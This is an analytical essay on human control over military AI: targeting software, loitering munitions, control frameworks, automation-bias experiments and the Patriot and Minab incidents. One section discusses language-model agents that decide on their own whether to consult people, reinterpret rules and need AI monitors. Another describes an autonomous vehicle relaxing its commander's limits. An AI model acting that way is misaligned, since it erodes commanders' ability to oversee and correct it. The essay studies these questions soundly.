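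For decades, armed forces made fairly limited use of autonomous weapons, which fire when sensor data matches a target. According to the ICRC, these weapons have been used against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there were no civilians and often under human supervision. The ICRC warns that armed forces are now loosening the limits on where and against what they use them. The more they do so with image classifiers, the less true it is that the trigger is the part with the least AI.

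### Does the commanding software make the decision?

In their CSIS paper on defining autonomy, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande take the argument further than most. They start from the Pentagon's definition, which depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Orchestration software combines sensor data, assigns targets and can determine what to strike and when. They conclude that "the locus of lethal decisionmaking is not the thing that flies" but the software that commands it, and want the legal definition to cover that software.

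Their reasoning about the definition is sound. If software chose targets and sent drones to attack them without anyone's approval, it would be odd to call only the drones autonomous. But the claim overstates current practice. They write that the software will "soon" choose and attack targets without a human operator, and in the typical Ukrainian or Russian mission they describe, a commander still decides whether to engage. Their figure that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides shows how badly both armies need software to coordinate drones, but not that the software decides whom to attack. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), a summary of the paper, omits "soon" and describes the software as already selecting and engaging targets. The public evidence on Maven and Delta doesn't support that.

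Decision-support systems fall outside the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons because a person decides. But Sari observes that some software may reduce the operator's decision to confirming a result. If a commander approves everything on a software-generated list, Bondar and Mande are right in practice about where the decision is made, whatever the software's legal category.

### Dashboards and senior leaders

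Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, worries less about AI in weapons than about generals and politicians who trust their dashboards too much. He told Schneider that armed forces have strong reasons to get weapons right. Soldiers' lives depend on them, testers examine them before use, and a responsible person has to activate them. Senior leaders don't necessarily have comparable training, procedures or incentives when they use AI, though a system such as Maven may give them increasingly specific recommendations. A leader who believes a faulty assessment could order the wrong campaign, which is a larger error than a faulty munition hitting one school.

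Horowitz is speaking mainly about the United States and allows that other armed forces may be less careful. Whoever sent an experimental drone over the apartment blocks of Zaporizhzhia seems to be an example. If an army loads one classifier onto 10,000 drones, all of them will tend to make the same mistakes. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone-warfare specialist whom Reason interviewed, is most worried about swarms, in which one error could spread across dozens or hundreds of weapons. Horowitz is "not terribly worried" about that risk for the United States.

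Neither ranking is based on measurements. In the detailed public accounts from Ukraine, drones that chose their own targets killed about five people, while US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in one day in Iran. The difference in scale favours Horowitz's view that the command level deserves more attention, though no public record shows how many of those strikes depended on Maven's output.

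### Why "how much AI?" may be the wrong question

Wood and colleagues would examine each system separately instead of asking how much AI each step contains. Face recognition can confuse two people. Software that translates intercepted radio traffic can mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. A swarm may behave in ways that no supervisor can follow. GAMECHANGER, the Pentagon's search tool for its own policy documents, raises few concerns because it mostly retrieves text rather than writing it. All four count as military AI, but ranking them by how much AI they contain would be of little use in understanding any of them.

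When they apply this approach to targeting, they partly support the argument about the trigger. Software that nominates targets lets people hand over the morally and legally serious task of choosing whom to attack. Drones that can finish an attack on their own after losing their link mainly raise questions of reliability, because people have already set narrow limits on what the drones may do. They add that intelligence software and target-nomination software can make the same mistake, and that the consequences differ only because people use the output differently.

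This fits the table better than a single rule about triggers. Its weakness is that systems that look acceptable one at a time can fail together. In the Christo story, the analyst could have taken a doubtful translation and a borderline risk score as support for each other. Somebody has to examine the combination as well as the parts. Reliability alone can also be a grave concern when nobody can stop the attack.

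### The last chance to stop

People can correct a wrong label, a bad nomination or a mistaken approval only until the weapon fires. The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell made this argument in 2014. As MacIntosh, who defends some uses of fire-and-forget weapons, summarises it, the moment before the lethal effect is the last chance to reconsider, and having no human decide then is arguably abdicating responsibility for the death. David Deptula, the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the most important policy and ethical issue is whether humans will keep making the decision to strike.

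A late check can catch changes that happen after an earlier one. Suppose an analyst correctly identifies the rocket launcher at 10:00 and a school bus stops beside it at 10:04. Only someone who can see the road then, and can still call off the missile, can save the children. A late check can in principle also catch mistakes from every previous stage, whether software or people made them.

The person who makes the final decision to fire depends on information from the earlier steps. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

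Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have changed the outcome, but still wants a human to make every lethal decision in close ground combat. A person has to judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and Ramos argues that more data will not give a computer that judgement. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. The case is better evidence for improving the inputs than for keeping a human at the trigger, since a human was there and got it wrong. It does show that a person can take responsibility in a way a classifier cannot, since Ramos told the commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

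In the best-known example of human restraint, human judgement worked at the detection stage, well before the trigger. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* describes a Soviet officer who declined to act on computer data that indicated an American nuclear attack. The officer was Stanislav Petrov, and the alarm, in 1983, was false. His job was to report warnings up a chain of command, and other people would have had to order any retaliation. The case therefore supports scrutiny of the early steps at least as much as it supports having a human at the last one.

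Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. Five seconds might be enough to notice a school bus, but not to find out that a translation was wrong. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in that time. An operator whose link is jammed couldn't use the five seconds. Armed forces need both early checks to catch bad identifications and late checks to catch changes at the scene.

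### Little AI, but full moral and legal weight

A landmine contains no AI, yet governments considered mines and booby-traps serious enough to negotiate separate rules for them, in Amended Protocol II to the UN's convention on conventional weapons. A soldier who shoots a prisoner with an old rifle commits a war crime, even though the rifle has no software. How serious an attack is depends on what it does to people and whether anyone had good grounds for it, not on how sophisticated the firing mechanism is.

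The law of war works in much the same way. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The duty is the same whether the weapon is a rifle or a drone with a neural network. A crew can verify a particular launcher before firing at it, but they can't do the same for a vehicle when they send a weapon to search a valley, because the weapon hasn't found the vehicle yet.

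Lawyers disagree about when the verification must be finished. Sari reads the ICRC as suggesting that the operator must complete it before launching the weapon. Sari argues that this is impossible, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack and so continues until the weapon has identified it. If Sari is right, some of the legal work must happen after launch, even if the release command is one line of fixed code. The same goes for proportionality, the rule against attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Nobody can finish weighing the harm to bystanders against the value of destroying a vehicle without knowing which vehicle it is and who is near it.

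## Who controls what, and at what point is it settled?

Many people make the decisions behind an attack, often months or years before the weapon finds its target. Suppose the army with the launcher problem sends a loitering munition with an image classifier to search the valley. An operator can call it off while the radio link works. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Decision | Who makes it | Time before impact | Who can still reverse it |
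|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: which pictures the classifier learns from | The manufacturer's engineers | Two years | The manufacturer, by retraining the model; the defence ministry, by rejecting the weapon |
| Target profile: this type of rocket launcher | The ministry and the manufacturer | 18 months | Mission planners, but only by choosing another profile the software offers |
| Confidence threshold: 0.9 | Test officials | One year | Planners, until launch, if the software lets them change it |
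| Legal review of the weapon | Government lawyers | Ten months | The ministry, by ordering a new review |
| Rules of engagement | Ministers and senior commanders | Three weeks | The same people; a local commander may make them stricter |
| Target nomination: launchers thought to be in this valley | An intelligence analyst | Six hours | Targeting staff and the commander, until launch |
| Area and time limits: four square kilometres, 20 minutes of searching | Mission planners | Two hours | The commander, until launch |
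| Approval (the human authorisation) | The commander | 40 minutes | The commander, until launch |
| Launch | The crew | 25 minutes | Nobody can undo it, but the operator can call off the attack |
| Choice of vehicle and release command for the dive | The munition's software | Eight seconds | The operator, if the link works and eight seconds are enough |
| Abort | The operator | Until about two seconds | The commander, by ordering another launch |

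Half an hour before impact, the commander can still shrink the search area, ask for a higher threshold or cancel the mission. After launch, the commander can only abort, and jamming can prevent that too.

The people with the authority to make a decision often lack knowledge that would help them make it well. The test officials know how the classifier performed on their range but not how many lorries use this valley. The commander knows about the lorries but may never have heard of the threshold. The munition could still hit a lorry even if every person in the table acted reasonably.

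### One ordinary air strike

Control is divided in much the same way in operations without autonomous weapons. Merel Ekelhof, who studied targeting for the Dutch defence and foreign ministries, used this to criticise the whole debate. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) argues that "meaningful human control" is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do in targeting. Ekelhof goes through a single mission in detail in an earlier version of the argument, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018).

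A crewed F-16 sets out at night to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, the recommended weapons, the aim point and a forecast of cloud and heavy rain. The "find" step then consists mostly of flying to a point from which the bombs can reach the target. The pilot cannot see the compound and never gathers intelligence about it or analyses the law, relying instead on the intelligence staff, lawyers and commander who approved the target. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates.

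The pilot gives the release command, but the human authorisation came from headquarters. Article 36, the British campaign group that put meaningful human control at the centre of the diplomatic debate, holds that pressing a fire button on a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. The pilot of an ordinary crewed jet might fail that test. By contrast, in a similar case, an article in Just Security counts a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range as having meaningful control, even though everything the pilot knows comes from sensors.

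Ekelhof thinks we should ask whether the armed force as an organisation controls the critical decisions, and that it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot has control. Several people make these decisions at different points, sometimes before anyone has considered which weapon to use. The research included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, so it is good evidence of how air forces divide the work.

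The compound example is less help in deciding how much control is enough, because the target doesn't move and the risk to civilians is low provided that the crew follow the planners' precautions. In other missions a pilot may know even less. Ekelhof notes that a crew sent against a target that has just appeared may get too little information to know what type of target it is. An organisation can also divide control among so many people that everyone assumes someone else has checked.

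### Agency shared between people and machines

Ekelhof divides control mainly among people. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) focuses more on what happens between people and software. Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, defines agency as the capacity to make choices and act, and argues that people and AI systems now share it, without claiming that software has intentions of its own. In Bode's view, the decision comes out of the interaction, so nobody can understand it by studying the person and the program separately.

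In the fictional example, an analyst had three minutes to review Christo's risk score. The score directed the analyst's attention to Christo, and the surveillance drone would not have been sent without both the score and the analyst's confirmation.

Bode criticises the assumption, common in British and American planning, that armies can give machines the tasks machines do best and leave people the rest. Automating one task changes the others. For instance, people who only have to watch a machine find it hard to stay alert. A person placed at the end of the process may therefore only appear to be in control.

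Bode places working arrangements on a spectrum from mostly human to mostly machine agency and suggests that armed forces map their own practices on it. Giving the machine most of the agency may matter less in data processing than in target nomination. But the spectrum has no units, so two officers could place the same system at different points and have no way to settle the disagreement. Data processing is also hard to separate from target nomination, because it can determine which objects anyone can nominate.

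### What would make control meaningful?

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread partly because nobody had fixed its meaning, so many governments in the UN talks could support it while disagreeing about particular weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) set out an early version of the idea for delegates. Roff later explained, in an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, that the idea covered the processes and doctrines people create over time to manage war, and never required physical control of the weapon. On that reading, almost every row of the table can count as control.

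*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) is more specific, listing four elements that recur in the definitions: trained operators who get clear information, a way for them to intervene in time, a weapon that behaves predictably in tests, and a system of accountability from design to retirement. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, published by the Modern War Institute, argues that a separate standard adds nothing on information, because the law of war already requires attackers to gather it about the target and the weapon's effects. This objection is weaker against the demand for time to intervene, which the F-16 pilot no longer has once the bombs are released.

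The most detailed proposal, Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, gives people three roles based on the purposes of control. They must be able to stop a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, they must be in a position to answer for a crime, and they, not a machine, must make the decisions that affect people's lives. The last role would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that future weapons might obey the law of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose autonomous weapons even if he is right.

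Amoroso and Tamburrini then adapt a five-level scale from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and state where each level would be acceptable.

| Level | What the person does | When they would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests | By default |
| 3 | Approves a target that software has selected | If governments agree an exception, for example for targets planned in advance, or in deserts and on the high seas where there are no civilians |
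| 4 | Supervises and can abort | If governments agree an exception, and only for defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
| 5 | Sets the mission and then takes no part | Never, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of target is still traceable to a person |

The exceptions would be if-then rules about what the weapon attacks, where, and how it works. A classifier trained on data, or the ability to loiter, would push a weapon towards levels 1 and 2. The munition over the valley has both. If its link fails, it operates at level 5, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would presumably prohibit the mission.

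They support their strict line with the history of the Brimstone, a British missile that could search for targets inside a box its user had drawn on the map. That mode did not comply with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had existing missiles modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. Rules of engagement usually come late in the process, but here they forced engineers to change the weapon.

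The scale starts at target selection, which limits what it can measure. An officer who picks from a list produced by Lavender or Maven is at level 2, which is acceptable by default, whether the officer studies the evidence for an hour or glances at a name. Amoroso and Tamburrini know that people tend to trust machines too much, and their three roles would exclude rubber-stamp approval, though the levels alone would not.

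The UN expert group has since moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which adds context as another point on which governments can disagree. The older phrase, "meaningful human control", still has supporters, including DiNapoli (2026), who argues in *The End of the Loop* that it should apply to the Pentagon's AI in general, not just its weapons.

### Command through instructions fixed in advance

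Some researchers think "control" is the wrong requirement for a weapon that acts too fast for a person to follow, or so slowly that nobody can stay attentive. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that a commander take responsibility beforehand by signing an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide.

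The commander would first work through the mission in simulation with lawyers and technical experts, slowing down a fast weapon or speeding up a slow one until people could follow and judge each decision. The directive would then record what the system can do, the terrain and weather it is fit for, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and risk tolerance, who is responsible for each function, and what the machine must log. In Devitt's view, a commander who signed with only partial information would not be fully responsible, because a choice made without the relevant facts isn't really the commander's own.

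For the valley, this would clearly improve on the arrangement in the table. One commander would have to learn the threshold and where the training pictures came from before accepting them, so that person would finally have both the knowledge and the authority.

Devitt acknowledges a weakness in the medical model. Plenty of evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to produce the intended outcomes, because patients' conditions change quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a person, can be limited to a few functions and cannot change its mind about the agreement. This answers only part of the problem, because medical directives often fail when the situation is not the one the patient imagined, and a perfectly obedient machine would still carry out the wrong instruction in that case.

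Hepworth and colleagues try to solve this by giving the machine more discretion. They model human command on mission command, in which an officer explains the purpose and limits of an operation and subordinates work out how to carry it out. In their fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a robotic vehicle, with orders to stay concealed and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves once contact returns.

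On a one-hour journey, the difference between 5 and 7 per cent is just over a minute, so most people would accept the vehicle's choice. Hepworth and colleagues treat it as disciplined initiative. A munition that relaxed its limits in the same way might follow a launcher a few hundred metres beyond its search area, into a village that the planners had drawn the boundary to exclude. A commander judges a strike lawful partly because of its limits, so a weapon that can relax them changes the decision the commander made.

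### When software takes the initiative

Devitt's directive and the five-level scale both assume that people decide what the mission is and what information counts. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026), Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, argues that AI agents built on language models undermine that assumption when they combine battlefield data and manage operations, well before any weapon is involved.

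A commander might tell such an agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and ask it to identify which one. The agent would break the goal into smaller tasks, send a drone for a closer look, rate one camera as more reliable than another, and detect a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes. Older software could do little of this unless programmers had anticipated the question.

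Davidovic argues that initiative and interpretation move from people to the agent. Conventional software refers a case to a person at a point its designers set, such as a confidence level, whereas an agent can decide for itself whether to ask a person, collect more data or carry on. The table doesn't include this decision, which affects whether several of the others reach a person at all. The agent also interprets the commander's words and works out which conflicting reports to believe. Even if programmers write a rule for when the agent must ask a person, a language model may interpret that rule. The agent's memory of earlier missions can also make it treat two situations differently when they look identical to an observer.

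Davidovic then sets a modest minimum for human judgement. It must be a main part of the explanation for why this target was hit and not another. If an agent chose and interpreted the data, Davidovic thinks the agent mostly explains the choice of target. Someone who disagrees could reply in three ways.

People designed and tested the agent, so the system already reflects their judgement. Davidovic accepts that people don't need to decide every step, but argues that when an agent rewrites its own subgoals, the outcome is too far from anything the developers or the commander intended.

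People could also supervise the agent live. But it makes too many choices too quickly for a person to follow, so the supervisor would need a second agent to monitor the first. The supervisor would then be judging whether the monitoring works rather than whether a truck is a lawful target.

A person could still approve the strike. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor whose police officer reports a sighting of the suspect and a matching gun but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor signs the charges, but the officer's selection of evidence explains why they are wrong.

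The prosecutor comparison is persuasive, but it also applies to armies without AI. Ekelhof's pilot depends completely on evidence that other people selected. The difference is that those people can explain what they left out, and their judgement is still human, so the F-16 strike meets Davidovic's minimum. An AI agent that kept a readable record of the evidence it rejected would reduce this difference, if someone had time to read it.

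The argument also depends on language models being central to battle-management software. Davidovic finds no public evidence that this is true of Anduril's Lattice, the main example, and is unsure how far such uses have gone in practice. The Pentagon's plans for a network of agents make that more likely. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and some rules that no language model can interpret. If engineers can build such rules, people could take back part of the initiative. For example, a fixed rule could send every proposed target to an analyst together with the evidence against it.

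### Can control before launch replace control during the attack?

The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this, within limits, for targets that planners already know about. They reject it for weapons that search for targets, because conditions may change after people can no longer respond. The seriousness of this problem depends on which conditions change.

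If the launcher drives out of the valley, the area limit stops the munition from following. The planners foresaw this possibility, and the munition can measure its own position. If a family shelters beside the launcher, the planners may well have foreseen that too, but the target profile has no condition about bystanders. If friendly troops capture the launcher and start driving it home, it still matches the target profile, and only someone who knew about the capture and could reach the munition could stop the attack.

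Control before launch can therefore replace later control only for changes that people anticipated and the weapon can detect. Other changes become more likely with time. Suppose that events that would make the commander cancel the attack, but that the munition can't detect, occur in this valley at a steady average rate of one every ten hours. The chance of at least one in *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/10). This is about 6 per cent for the forty minutes between approval and impact, and 59 per cent for a Harpy that circles for nine hours. To keep the chance below 1 per cent, the commander would have to approve the attack no more than six minutes before impact, with an up-to-date view of the valley.

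The rate is invented, and it would be far lower over open ocean than in a town. But the calculation shows why a time limit is a form of control, and why a short engagement by a ship's gun differs from a long search even if both weapons are equally autonomous. The time should be counted from when somebody last looked at the valley, which may be well before launch.

Keeping a person involved until the end helps only if that person can learn about the change and act on it. The F-16 pilot, flying above the clouds, would not have seen a bus pull into the compound. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms mainly in disaster response, Longo (2026) warns that operators can remain formally responsible while losing the practical means to interrupt. The operator in the table has about six seconds to abort after the software chooses a vehicle, which is too little time to find out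 who is driving the launcher.

Planners can reduce the risk by deciding beforehand what the weapon does when it is unsure or loses its link. It made sense for the rescue vehicle to keep going, because stopping might have killed the patient. If a munition searching a valley breaks off, usually the only losses are the munition and the chance to hit a launcher, so its directive could require it to break off. That rule would be riskier for a ship's gun facing a missile, since the missile could kill the crew if the gun held fire. Even a strict rule to break off works only when the software detects a problem, and the software would give the captured launcher a score well above 0.9.

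## Does human approval catch the machine's mistakes?

In nearly every official account of military AI, a person approves the strike. That approval protects people only if the person refuses mistaken proposals. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. It can lead an analyst watching the valley to accept a box that the software has drawn round a tractor (an error of commission), or to never check a side road because the software drew no box there (an error of omission).

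Evidence of automation bias comes from aviation and, more recently, from AI-assisted work such as medical diagnosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts it.

### Experiments on people who take advice from software

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. They had to go by the wings and tail, and had at most ten seconds per picture. A "team member" then offered an opinion, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. This adviser was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin,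 2026) compares the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who did the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough for people to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task, Kahn and colleagues put the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

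They also report a larger problem in the opposite direction, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Cadets failed to switch to a correct AI answer in 44.4 per cent of rounds, and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably much too high, because they seem to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The public's results cover 1,592 rounds, which is close to the total of about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice that the design would have produced (702 people, five easy rounds each, AI advice in four of nine conditions).

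West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and this training may explain why they did better than the public. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. But the cadets were volunteers, and they got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, against 52 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but they say they cannot prove that training caused it. The cadets were also students answering a survey, not soldiers in combat.

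A little training could even make matters worse. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) was the first paper to analyse the 2022 answers, which came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. It found that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers on an algorithm's advice, more so than people who knew almost nothing about AI. The survey compared different people and did not track anyone through training, so it is only weak evidence that a one-day briefing might raise an officer's trust in the software faster than it improves their judgement.

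People defer to a machine far more when they cannot check its answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants it could make mistakes, and its opinions were random.

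When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and 67.3 per cent in the second, which had 423. Accuracy fell when the robot disagreed, from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second, which is worse than chance. Participants were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

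Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task bore no resemblance to real military procedures, and they did not test soldiers. Their percentages also aren't directly comparable with the West Point ones, because they count only cases in which the adviser disagreed. A possible explanation for the contrast is that the cadets could look at the aircraft's tail again, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. The participants who changed their answer when the robot disagreed had also been less confident in their first answer, averaging 49 per cent, against 66 per cent for those who kept theirs.

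People seem less prone to automation bias when they have experience with the actual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used online gig workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field. The bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts doing realistic work.

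Automation bias may have less to do with machines than its name implies. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant, a robot for 41 of them and a person for 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. After the assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a person. When the assistant then recommended the opposite, 28 of those 30 changed again. The dilemma had no correct answer. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets may have reconsidered on their own. Still, replacing the robot with a person would not obviously have made the cadets more independent.

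Very reliable software can also make people check its output less carefully, because an analyst who has seen 500 correct boxes in a row has little reason to study the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### How many false alerts can a reviewer remove?

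Suppose a detector searches images of 10,000 objects, 100 of which are military targets. It finds 95 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other objects. Only about a third of its alerts are correct, because the other objects far outnumber the targets. A person then reviews each alert.

| | Targets | Other objects | Share that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects in the images | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
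| The detector's alerts | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Alerts a careful reviewer approves | 90 | 59 | 60% |
| Alerts a hurried reviewer approves | 90 | 178 | 34% |

Both reviewers approve 95 per cent of the correct alerts. The careful reviewer rejects 70 per cent of the false alerts, and the hurried one 10 per cent. The hurried reviewer therefore raises the share of correct alerts by about one percentage point, and an official could still truthfully say that a human had approved every target.

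Even careful review leaves 59 wrong objects on the list. For nine in ten approvals to be correct, the reviewer would have to reject about 95 per cent of the false alerts, which are by definition the non-targets that the software rated most like targets. Neither reviewer can recover the five targets that the detector missed.

The share of alerts that are right also depends on how many of the objects are targets. If one object in ten were a target, about 84 per cent of the alerts would be right before anyone reviewed them. An army searching a known tank park therefore depends much less on its reviewers to catch false alerts than one searching a city.

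### The time needed to review 1,000 targets

If two people had each spent 20 minutes on every one of the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran, the work would have taken 40,000 minutes, or about 667 hours. Doing it within the same day would take about 28 people at work at every moment, or 84 people in eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds a target, the time that Israeli officers reportedly gave each name from Lavender, one person could finish in under six hours. (Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about Lavender's review times were probably wrong.)

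Careful review doesn't require an especially large staff. Planners knew about many of these targets beforehand, and eight or nine people could have done the 667 hours of work in ten ordinary working days. When a headquarters reviews planned targets in seconds, it's usually because it chose to set a short deadline or assign too few staff. There is less time for careful review when targets appear during the fighting.

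More time helps only if the reviewer has other evidence to check. A second look at the same blurred picture may add very little, but a new picture from another angle could settle the matter at once. The Patriot shootdowns and the strike on Minab went wrong partly because the people who approved them lacked such evidence or did not use it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, learned from one of the manufacturer's engineers that the logic for this mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to misidentify a target. The Army's first instructions therefore told crews not to use the automatic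 mode. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that this caution faded after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army was pleased with the results.

Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew checked for the coded radio reply that friendly aircraft send automatically, got no answer, and fired. The Patriot missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

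The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) attributes the accident to a series of faults. Programmers had based the computer's criteria on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's identification equipment had failed, probably because it lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

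The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The crew did check whether the aircraft replied to the identification signal, but this told them almost nothing new, because the computer's criteria for a hostile missile already included the lack of a reply. When they found that the aircraft was silent, that seemed to confirm the computer's answer. A call to an air traffic controller who knew that a Tornado was due could have contradicted the computer.

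After that accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Some days later, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only for them to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18.

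In the second case, nobody approved a mistaken identification. The director believed that a human still had to decide, but the order to get ready had in effect become the release command. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during that phase of the war. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles and the other two, 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few to calculate a reliable error rate, but the record helps explain why the crews trusted the computer, since most of what it identified as missiles were missiles. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley's conclusion that automation in the hands of an inadequately trained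 crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Patriot had no trained model, so automation bias doesn't depend on AI.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation based on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. When the article appeared in September, the Pentagon had not released the inquiry's report and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. The officials describe a series of smaller failures rather than one disastrous decision.

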